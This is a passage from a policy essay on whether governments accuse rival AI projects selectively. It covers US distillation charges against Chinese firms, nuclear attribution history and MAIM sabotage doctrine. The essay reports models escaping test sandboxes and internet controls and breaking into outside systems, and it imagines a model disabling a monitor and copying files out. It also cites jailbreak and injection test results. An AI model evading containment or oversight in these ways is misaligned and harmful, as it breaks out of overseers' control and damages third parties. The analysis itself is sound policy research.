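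The proposed list would be selective by design because it would cover only attacks on American models. An American company that distilled a Chinese model would not appear on it. The bill's references to "countries of concern" suggest that companies from allied countries might be left off too. In cyber attribution, officials usually decide case by case whom to name, but here Congress would make part of that decision in advance.

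Critics have also objected to the standard of proof. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes experts' concerns that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can change at will. The experts would prefer the bill to require deliberate account fraud together with systematic extraction. They also worry that the list could rest on companies' own disclosures, and want Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. Outsiders could use these summaries to judge the accusations, but they still would not know whom the government had left off the list.

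### From one name to six

Freifeld reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department was holding off on adding DeepSeek to the trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, even though a committee of several government agencies had judged the company a national security risk. This closely resembles the halted sanctions over Salt Typhoon and is one of the clearer examples of sparing a rival in the AI dispute. The Pentagon, however, added Alibaba that month to a list of companies it links to the Chinese military.

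On 22 July Kratsios publicly named a company, writing on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's new Fable model to build its own K3, using an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He also alleged that Moonshot had trained its models on advanced American servers, which it had either newly acquired or used through Thailand. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. Moonshot did not reply to Johnson's request for comment.

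The fullest official accusation came on 8 September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process) since at least late 2024, and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They also advised American companies to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, so that the copied data would be worth less.

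The agencies listed the American models that each company had allegedly targeted. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) called the detail "unusually specific". However, the agencies dated DeepSeek's extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among its sources, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 appeared in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. DeepSeek later updated R1 and V3, which may explain some of the mismatch, but either the dates or the list must be partly wrong.

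Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download, so using its outputs would not require a fraudulent account. These flaws suggest that the agencies compiled the lists carelessly, but they do not clear the companies, since Anthropic had independently described campaigns by four of the six. The agencies' entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot also do not say how many accounts or requests were involved or explain how investigators traced them.

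The agencies wrote only that the campaigns were "likely" carried out with the Chinese government's awareness. Knowing about a company's conduct without directing it would not normally make a state legally responsible. By November the language was stronger. In the foreword to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China, the two chairmen wrote that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap." The report has a classified annex, so outsiders cannot tell whether new evidence prompted the change.

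### China's reply

China responded to the September advisory within a day. Its commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as "a common practice for mutual learning", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also accused the United States of double standards and said some American companies had disclosed that they distilled Chinese models, but did not name them. The foreign ministry dismissed the charges as smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). An embassy spokesman told Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, that the accusations were a "deliberate attack" on China's progress.

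Chinese officials usually answer hacking charges with a denial and a counter-accusation, but here the commerce ministry mostly defended distillation. In Finnemore and Hollis's terms, the Americans had made an opening bid for a rule against unauthorised distillation, and China rejected it. But the ministry's statement, as Xinhua reported it, defended distillation in general, which the American agencies had already described as "legitimate and useful", and did not address the more specific charge about fraudulent accounts.

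The ministry also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies, though it remained willing to discuss AI with Washington. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that, as of mid-October, the United States had put no company on the Entity List over distillation. Anthropic changed its products to make Claude's reasoning harder to extract.

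Congress was still considering its response. On 22 October members of both parties proposed a second, milder bill directing the standards agency NIST to write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson (2026), *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In mid-November Hansen was still urging the government to pass the Model Theft Act (Hansen (2026), *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*).

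The administration acted sooner on chips. In November it restricted remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The chip rule could therefore hurt the accused companies more than the accusations have, and it does not require the government to prove that any of them distilled anything.

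### Whether Western developers do the same

Fudan's critique gives three examples of Western developers building on other people's models. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna were trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In March 2026 the American company Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, released the model Composer 2. Developers soon noticed an internal label that pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and an Anysphere co-founder admitted that Composer 2 was built on it.

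These examples show that the practice is widespread, but none closely resembles the conduct Anthropic described. Alpaca and Vicuna were university projects whose creators openly explained what they had done. Anysphere started from model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that Moonshot had published for others to use, which is not distillation from outputs and required no false accounts. Its fault was not crediting Moonshot at first.

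Fudan's other charge of hypocrisy is stronger. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading about seven million pirated books. Elon Musk mocked the company's later complaint about distillation by asking how anyone dared to steal what Anthropic had stolen from human programmers. In an article on Moonshot, Johnson also notes that American developers trained their models largely on other people's work, which critics say they took without consent or payment.

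Kratsios wrote that there was "nothing innovative" about systematically extracting and copying American innovations. Writers and programmers could say much the same about the companies he was defending. A defender of the American position can argue that collecting text from the open internet is different from opening thousands of accounts under false names, but that distinction does not cover pirated books, and Kratsios described the offence more broadly than account fraud.

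None of this proves that American developers distil each other's models through false accounts, and they may have less need to, because a company in California can usually buy access to a rival's model openly. Using the answers to train a competing product would break the rival's terms, but it would leave none of the proxies and false identities that Anthropic used to trace the Chinese campaigns. Investigators would therefore be less likely to catch it, even if they looked just as hard.

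### Government tests of Chinese and American models

The US government has also published tests of Chinese models. The most detailed is *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, released in September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models generally did better, especially at software engineering and cybersecurity.

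The security results were worse for DeepSeek. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were working on. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

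These figures give some support to the claim that Chinese models have weak safeguards, but they do not show that distillation was the reason. A developer can also neglect safeguards on a model it built without distillation. CAISI ran the same security tests on both countries' models, which was fair, but it tested for Chinese propaganda and not for any American equivalent. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

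The government has also published unflattering results about an American model. In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The US institute reported that publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's safeguards in most cases. Anthropic had cooperated with the tests before releasing the model, whereas anyone can test DeepSeek's published weights without asking. The US institute presented Claude's weakness as one shared by other AI systems, while Lutnick presented DeepSeek's as a reason to avoid foreign products.

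According to the November 2026 House report, NIST had identified a model from Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, as the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber operations. An American developer reported in September that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, at about the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The chairmen warned that anyone could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

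This is closer to an accusation of unsafe development than anything in the distillation dispute, and it does not depend on whether Zhipu copied anybody. An American company had built a similarly capable model five months earlier but considered it too dangerous for general release, whereas Zhipu made its model available to everyone. Criticising only Zhipu for the release would not be selective, because the two companies acted differently.

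The House report also describes a case of misuse in which hackers breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly using a Chinese-made tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attackers are responsible for what they did with the tool, much as the governments that used NSO's spyware were responsible for their hacking. A developer that makes such misuse easy may also deserve criticism, but that is a separate charge from carrying out the attacks.

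### How hazards in American projects became public

The public learned of comparable hazards in American projects mainly because the developers reported them. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hansen, who cites OpenAI's account, adds that models from Anthropic and Meta have hacked outside organisations.

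OpenAI later disclosed another containment failure, in which a research model gained limited internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It has since cut off live internet access during frontier training and built a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

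On 5 November, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of Anthropic made with access to the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

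METR was not accusing Anthropic of wrongdoing. Faster research is a hazard mainly because safety work and outside oversight may not keep up. But the assessment shows the limits of relying on a company's cooperation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The reason may be sound, but readers cannot check it, just as they usually cannot check a government's claim that publishing would expose a secret source.

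American authorities have acted against at least one American developer. On 12 June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic responded by disabling them worldwide. Freifeld reports that officials feared military intelligence users in China and other countries might deploy the models. They worried more about who might get the technology than about how Anthropic had developed it.

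A foreign government could have criticised OpenAI without investigating, because the company had already published the facts. It could not have justified silence by citing doubt about the culprit or the need to protect a source, as governments can when an ally carries out a cyber operation. It might still have held back for fear that a public rebuke would discourage other companies from reporting their own failures.

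### How far the cases can be compared

All six companies in the September advisory are Chinese, which looks at least as one-sided as the record of cyber accusations. But on theft, there is no well-documented case of the US government keeping quiet about large-scale account fraud by an American or allied company, so it is unclear whether officials would have named a friendly company for the same conduct. Washington's decision to hold back the trade penalty on DeepSeek is better evidence of selectivity, but it favoured a company from a rival country rather than a friendly one.

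The American incidents of unsafe development are in some ways more serious than anything the US government has publicly documented about a Chinese project, because American models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Similar accidents may well have happened in China without anyone outside hearing of them. American developers have disclosed several of their own failures, so a count of published incidents could make them look more dangerous than companies that disclose nothing.

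The cases also involve private companies in only two countries. None concerns a frontier AI project run by an allied government, which would be the closest parallel to Stuxnet or Belgacom.

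## Whether accusations of dangerous AI development would favour allies

There is a simple argument that accusations about AI will repeat the pattern of accusations about hacking. The agencies that investigate hacking would also hold the evidence about dangerous AI projects, and the same alliances would influence what their governments published. Western governments would therefore accuse the states they already accuse of hacking and say nothing about their allies.

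### From hacking to AI

The claim about the agencies already has some support, since the NSA, CISA and the FBI, which investigate foreign hackers, also issued the September 2026 advisory on distillation. But distillation, like an intrusion, leaves traces on American companies' servers, while dangerous development mostly takes place inside the developer's own data centre. Satellite images can show the building and its power supply, but not whether a model is trying to get around its safety tests.

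Spies may not fill that gap. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold cites a report that DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. He also thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate than Western ones. If intelligence agencies can miss a major breakthrough, they can presumably miss a hazard too.

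Some of the best evidence about Chinese models comes from testing them. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox (an isolated test environment) run by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The institute needed access to the model, but no secret source, to discover this. Evidence from intelligence agencies would matter most for models that never leave the developer's servers, which may include the most dangerous ones.

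Alliances might also influence accusations about AI less than they influence cyber attribution. Stuxnet was aimed at one Iranian plant and did little harm elsewhere, so America's allies could ignore it. A model that escaped its developer's control might harm any country. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that if a state handed AI research over to AI systems, "even allies would justifiably be gravely concerned". But a concerned ally can complain in private, and the Belgacom case showed that even direct harm from an ally may not lead to a formal accusation.

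Accusations about AI would target a different mix of states from accusations about hacking. Russia, North Korea and Iran account for 111 of the 145 official cyber accusations counted earlier, but none of them is a leading AI developer. Western accusations about frontier AI projects would fall almost entirely on China even if the accusers were impartial. The number of accusations against each state would therefore be even weaker evidence about bias than it is for hacking.

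### Accusers with projects of their own

A government that makes a cyber accusation is usually the victim of the attack or an ally of the victim, whereas a government that accuses a foreign AI project may host a similar project at home. The United States does, since most of the leading developers are based there. Exempting domestic projects from accusation is likely to matter more than exempting allies' projects, because few allies have comparable ones.

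American AI developers are private companies, whereas Stuxnet was a government operation. But the government has made these companies' success a national goal. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Donald Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" when he rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026. An official who holds that view has little reason to publicly call an American project reckless.

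Officials also have more discretion over AI because states have not agreed on what counts as dangerous. The UN at least has norms for cyber operations, though governments argue about how they apply. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), American debate centres on whether frontier AI could threaten humanity, while Chinese policymakers largely see it as powerful but governable. In an essay on AI threats that September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote about political rumours spread with fake audio and video, and about American models that could help hackers attack China. An American accuser would probably not call the use of AI to spread rumours dangerous development.

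The two governments share some fears about extreme cases. A Chinese safety framework from 2024 did not rule out future AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. A 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Many American researchers worry about the same things. Officials have the most discretion over less extreme cases, such as a model that behaves badly in a test but causes no harm.

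A numerical threshold might narrow this discretion, but governments would still have to choose the number. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on arms control and AI, describes a nuclear example from early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. According to the essay, each figure reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. A limit on the computing power used to train a model would involve the same kind of judgement, and a country would have an obvious interest in a limit that its rival's projects crossed and its own did not.

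American companies often disclose the hazards in their own AI projects, which works against selectivity because official silence hides less than it did over Stuxnet. Rivals can also use these disclosures to make accusations without secret intelligence, as the Global Times did in an article published on 14 September. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) cited four incidents, disclosed by Anthropic, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It also cited OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyber capability under the company's safety policy.

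This openness depends on American frontier AI remaining mostly commercial. If the government moved the most advanced work into a classified programme, staff could face prosecution for talking about it, and outsiders might learn as little as they once did about the Olympic Games cyber operation.

### The same training run in four places

Suppose a developer is training a model to do AI research. During tests, the model switches off a monitoring program and twice copies files to a server outside the test environment. The managers know this but continue because a competitor is close behind. Where this happens determines who finds out and who says so publicly.

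If the developer were a Chinese company, its engineers would know about the tests, and perhaps its regulator would too. American intelligence might intercept a message about them, but it would first have to know where to look. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. If Washington did find out, a public accusation would strengthen the case for restricting chip exports and might put customers off a competitor. But it could also expose the source or upset a trade truce, which reportedly delayed penalties against DeepSeek.

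If an American company were responsible, more people who were free to talk would know, including staff and any outside evaluators. The company might disclose the incident, and Chinese officials would readily repeat it. The American government would gain little by adding its own accusation. It would also have less need to, because it can regulate a domestic company, as it did when it restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. The government may therefore have acted against an American project even if it has said nothing publicly.

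If an allied state built the project with American chips, Washington would probably know a lot about the hardware from export licences and suppliers. It might know little about the model's behaviour unless the ally or its engineers shared the test results. If it did learn of the warning signs, it could privately threaten to withhold more chips. A public accusation would embarrass a partner and raise the question of why the United States had approved the sale. China would be glad to make the accusation but might not know the facts. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that data centres will attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals, so China would at least have reason to look.

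If a small developer published a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power could download the model and test it, so researchers in many countries might notice the same behaviour. They would still know little about how the developer had trained the model or what its managers had ignored. Governments could criticise a small company at little political risk, and larger competitors that sell closed models would have a commercial reason to join in. But the accusation would come after others had downloaded the model, too late for the developer to recall it.

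Critics and defenders might also disagree about whether publishing the weights was wrong. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to investigate a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's escaped agents. The Straits Times reports that the more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the work.

A rough calculation shows where official silence would hide the most. Let *e* be the chance that somebody other than the American government exposes the warning signs, and *s* the chance that the government does. If these are independent, the chance that the public finds out is

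1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)

The figures below are invented. They compare a government that speaks 40% of the time with one that never does.

| Where the training takes place | Chance that others expose it | Public finds out if Washington speaks 40% of the time | Public finds out if Washington never speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company | 20% | 52% | 20% |
| American company | 80% | 88% | 80% |
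| Allied state's project | 10% | 46% | 10% |
| Small open-weight developer | 95% | 97% | 95% |

Washington's silence about the American company lowers the public's chance of finding out by 8 percentage points, while its silence about the allied project lowers it by 36. So the United States may exempt its own companies more often, but exempting an ally could conceal more. This depends on the allied project being secretive. The gap would be smaller if the ally had a free press and independent evaluators, or if the American project were classified.

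### What nuclear accusations looked like

Nuclear weapons provide a longer record of how governments treat a friend's dangerous technology. On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, designed to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere produce such a flash. Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa.

The White House appointed a panel of scientists led by Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The panel noticed a discrepancy between the satellite's two light sensors and concluded in 1980 that the signal had probably not come from a nuclear explosion. One possible explanation was that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite. Experts elsewhere in the government disagreed. In February 1980 President Jimmy Carter wrote in his diary that American scientists increasingly believed Israel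 had carried out a test. He did not say so publicly, and the United States has never officially blamed anyone.

Carter had good reasons to avoid accusing Israel. It had signed a peace treaty with Egypt that March, with his help. It had also signed the 1963 treaty against atmospheric tests, and a 1977 American law would have put its aid at risk if Washington had found that it had tested a bomb. But the doubts about the flash were real, so Vela is a better example of how ambiguous evidence can help a government that would rather not reach a conclusion than it is of selectivity. Warning signs in an AI project would often be at least as ambiguous. For example, a model that switches off a monitor may be scheming or may have a bug.

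American silence about Israel's wider nuclear programme is harder to explain by doubt. American intelligence concluded in 1974 that Israel had produced nuclear weapons. Historians infer from declassified documents that President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir had reached an understanding in 1969, under which Israel would not announce or test a weapon and the United States would stop pressing it. American officials still avoid publicly confirming that the arsenal exists, though they have spent decades denouncing the programmes of Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Those three countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel never did, so Israel did not break a promise, but this legal difference has little to do with how dangerous the weapons are.

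The United States did not always protect states aligned with the West. In August 1977 the Soviet Union warned that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. American intelligence found the site, and Western governments pressed South Africa to stop. President Carter then announced that South Africa had promised not to test. A rival had already made the accusation public, so the United States would have concealed little by staying silent. If China exposed an allied AI project, the United States might respond the same way.

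The claims about Iraq in 2003 were wrong, which is worse than being selective. On 5 February Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build nuclear ones. On 7 March the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents about uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later and found no stockpiles. Inspectors could test parts of the American accusation, but their findings did not stop governments that had already decided to act. No AI inspectorate has comparable access to frontier projects, so an accused developer could not even count on inspectors to contradict the charge.

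In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that governments with intelligence about a nuclear violation may want to expose it but often stay silent for fear of revealing how they learned of it. An international body that can keep secrets can help by checking the information and acting on it without publishing the source. Using data they collected on intelligence passed to the IAEA, Carnegie and Carson found that governments shared more after the agency became better at protecting it, and that there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities afterwards.

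This protects sources but does not solve selectivity. Carnegie and Carson themselves note that it gives well-informed states a subtle form of influence, since an agency that relies on their intelligence will hear mainly about the cases they choose to report. For example, the United States could tell the IAEA all it knew about Iran's nuclear activities while withholding what it knew about Israel's.

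In an earlier article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson offer a less partisan reason for silence. Publicising a violation can make violations look common and encourage other states to commit them. An American official might have stayed quiet about Israel partly because an announcement would have encouraged Egypt or Iraq to build a bomb. Similarly, a public warning that a friendly state was close to a dangerous AI breakthrough might lead others to speed up their own work instead of condemning it.

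### When an accusation could justify an attack

A false or partial accusation does more harm if it can justify an attack. That possibility is central to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a system of deterrence proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks wrote with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang (2025). Under MAIM, if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The paper mainly concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

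In Hendrycks and colleagues' account, a state would start by spying on a rival's AI project. If it saw a serious threat, it could covertly damage the training process, for example through an insider who tampered with the data. The paper cites Stuxnet as a model for this. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then physical attacks on it, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think states can already do much of this and that fear of it would make them hold back. They want governments to agree on these steps in advance, put data centres away from cities and allow some inspection, so that a crisis is less likely to get out of hand.

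Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after missiles have launched, whereas under MAIM it attacks before the harm occurs, when it believes that a rival's project poses an unacceptable risk. That belief is essentially an accusation of dangerous development, whether or not the government publishes it.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on AI policy, distinguishes two fears that could lead a state to sabotage an AI project. The state might fear that a rival will gain a strategic advantage, or that the project will produce an AI nobody can control. An ally's project mostly raises only the fear of losing control.

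Suppose a government values the damage from an uncontrolled AI at 100 units and thinks a project has a 5% chance of causing it. The expected damage is 5 units. If the project belongs to a rival, the government also sees a 40% chance that the rival will use it to gain power, which the government counts as a loss of 50 units. That adds 20, for a total of 25. If the government would lose 15 units by sabotaging a project, it will attack the rival's project and leave an identical allied one alone.

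A state that attacked a rival's AI project could publicly justify the attack entirely by the danger of losing control of the AI, which threatens everyone, even if rivalry accounted for four-fifths of its reasoning. Staying silent about an ally's equally dangerous project would make this easier, because accusing the ally would reveal that the same danger had not led the state to attack there.

Critics of MAIM worry that states would often misjudge which projects were dangerous. In AI Frontiers, Arnold gives the example of China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistaking this for a push towards superintelligence. Such errors could be common. For example, if one suspicious project in ten is dangerous, and intelligence analysts correctly flag 90% of the dangerous projects but also flag 20% of the harmless ones, a state that attacked every flagged project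 would attack two harmless projects for each dangerous one.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. States would be tempted to attack anyway, and MAIM would give them chances to warn each other and check the facts first. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the instability, but a recognised doctrine makes attacks easier to justify. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that governments, once they understand the stakes, will have little difficulty justifying sabotage to audiences at home and abroad. If so, it matters a great deal whether they apply the same standard to allies as to rivals.

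Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at the American think tank RAND, objected to the threat of sabotage itself. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, their paper *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* called it "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that sabotage is self-defence. But both sides can make this claim. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI to show that companies plan to hand research over to AI. A Chinese official could use the same quotations to argue for sabotaging American data centres.

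Another disagreement is over whether one country could pull ahead too quickly for its rivals to respond. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country would gain a decisive lead, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. David Abecassis argues that AI-run research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could suddenly widen a small gap, but that most projections still give rivals months or years to respond. If Abecassis is right, an accuser would have no time to gather support or let outsiders check its evidence before attacking, and other governments would have to judge the attack by whether they trusted the accuser.

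Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at AI research that runs fully autonomously, without the human direction that companies still provide. But they do not think deterrence needs precise lines. They point out that laws often use vague terms such as "reasonable" and still restrain people. That comparison leaves out the courts. A vague law can be fair because a judge with no stake in the case applies it to everyone, whereas under MAIM the accuser would decide what was reasonable and then carry out the punishment.

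This objection would apply less to a proposal that also restrained the accuser. *Refining MAIM*, published by MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, describes MAIM as a policy in which a country limits AI at home and threatens sabotage to make rivals do the same. If the United States kept the threat but dropped the domestic limits, it would be using MAIM to protect its lead.

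MAIM could also make selectivity less harmful in one way. If the United States watches Chinese projects and China watches American ones, each country's projects have a hostile observer with no reason to stay quiet. Together, two partisan accusers might expose more than one cautious, even-handed body would. Courts rely on a similar idea when they let each side argue its own case, but a judge then decides between them. The United States and China have no such judge, and neither government believes the other.

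The idea of attacking data centres has since reached policy debate in Washington. In September 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) described *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes. Stokes wanted the US government to plan for extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres, in case China was about to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches humans across most tasks. He also warned that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to a French article on the report, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. Chinese planners can read the report too, although it is the work of one former official and not American policy.

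Some researchers want to reduce the incentive to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests combining resilience with mutual restraint. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough can wait for better evidence before acting on an accusation.

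### Slowing down while the accuser races

An accused state has less reason to slow its AI development if it sees its accuser racing ahead. Slowing down could leave it weaker, and it may doubt that the accuser believes its own warnings. Events in September 2026 illustrate both problems.

On 8 September, the American agencies published their advisory on Chinese distillation. Two days later, according to Hindustan Times, Anthropic alleged that Chinese laboratories had routed users to Claude to capture training data, and that some users from China's armed forces and defence companies had entered weapons plans. On 12 September, Amodei called for a global slowdown in AI development. He also wanted to stop China from buying chip-making equipment and using data centres remotely. Trump rejected the slowdown and said he wanted to keep America's lead.

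China's foreign ministry condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The Global Times called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Amodei had also said that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation, according to the same story. But his plan asked China to cooperate with the country that was restricting its access to chips, and Hindustan Times cites an estimate that China had only about one-seventh of America's computing power. A Chinese official could therefore reject those terms without doubting that AI is dangerous.

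It is harder to say whether racing shows that an accuser is insincere. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the accuser believes the work is dangerous. If a sincere government would slow its own projects half the time and an insincere one only 5% of the time, seeing no slowdown lowers the observer's belief to about 34%. But a sincere government might keep racing because it fears a reckless rival even more. If it would slow down only 10% of the time, seeing no slowdown lowers the observer's belief only to 49%. China should not conclude much about American sincerity from the race alone, though it may do so. Hindustan Times reports that China worries that talk of AI safety is a pretext for preserving America's technological lead.

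Xin Qiang of Fudan University told the Global Times that containing China was crowding out safety in American policy. His criticism would be fair even if every American charge about distillation were true. But the article named risks only in American models, although it appeared a few weeks after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had bypassed the British sandbox. Chinese accusers also appear to leave their own country's models out of their criticism.

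China has its own reasons to be careful, and it has not needed Washington's approval to act on them. It published its first framework mentioning loss of control in 2024, well before the current accusations. In 2026 the government warned that a popular AI agent could leak data and banned state employees from using it. Xue Lan, the head of its expert committee on AI, has said that models should not improve themselves continuously without human involvement. But making rules for AI agents is easier than slowing the race, and Chinese laboratories want to build superintelligence as much as American ones do.

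The effect of selectivity is therefore difficult to separate from the effect of the race. If the United States stopped accusing China but kept building more powerful models, China would still fear falling behind. The United States would probably do more for restraint by limiting its own developers, even if it kept accusing China. Its accusations would be easier to take seriously because China could no longer call them hypocritical, and China would lose its main strategic reason to keep going.

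Public accusations can still make talks harder to arrange. Hindustan Times reported that hopes for an ambitious agreement faded when the distillation advisory came out, two weeks before Xi Jinping was due in the United States. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan, thought concrete joint steps were unlikely and "might also need some accident or crisis". Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University asked for less, telling the Associated Press that the two presidents only needed to acknowledge that AI posed risks to both countries.

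The summit went a little further than that. According to Axios, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither commits either country to slowing AI development, but a government that receives a warning privately can act on it without appearing to give in to a rival.

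## Proposals for more even-handed accusations

A reform can remove one reason for staying silent about a cyber operation, such as fear of a rival's retaliation, but leave others, such as dependence on an ally's intelligence.

### Attribution by outsiders

Third-party attribution would give the investigation to a body that is not the victim, the accused or an ally of either. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a study by the think tank RAND that Microsoft paid for, contains the most detailed plan, a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of independent experts. Shany and Schmitt (2020) argue for an international body in *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations* but leave much of its design open. Florian Egloff argues for involving universities in *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia*.

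| Proposal | Members | Evidence | Output | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and colleagues | 20 to 40 experts from companies, universities and research organisations | The victim's networks, plus anything others volunteer | Public findings with a confidence level and any dissents | Funding, and no intelligence of its own |
| Shany and Schmitt | Officials, private experts or both | Forensic evidence, perhaps with confidential intelligence | Findings that may or may not be public | Powerful states see no need for it |
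| Egloff | Universities in several regions | Data from governments, companies and civil society | Independent research and checks on other accusers | Barriers between disciplines, access to data, risks to researchers |

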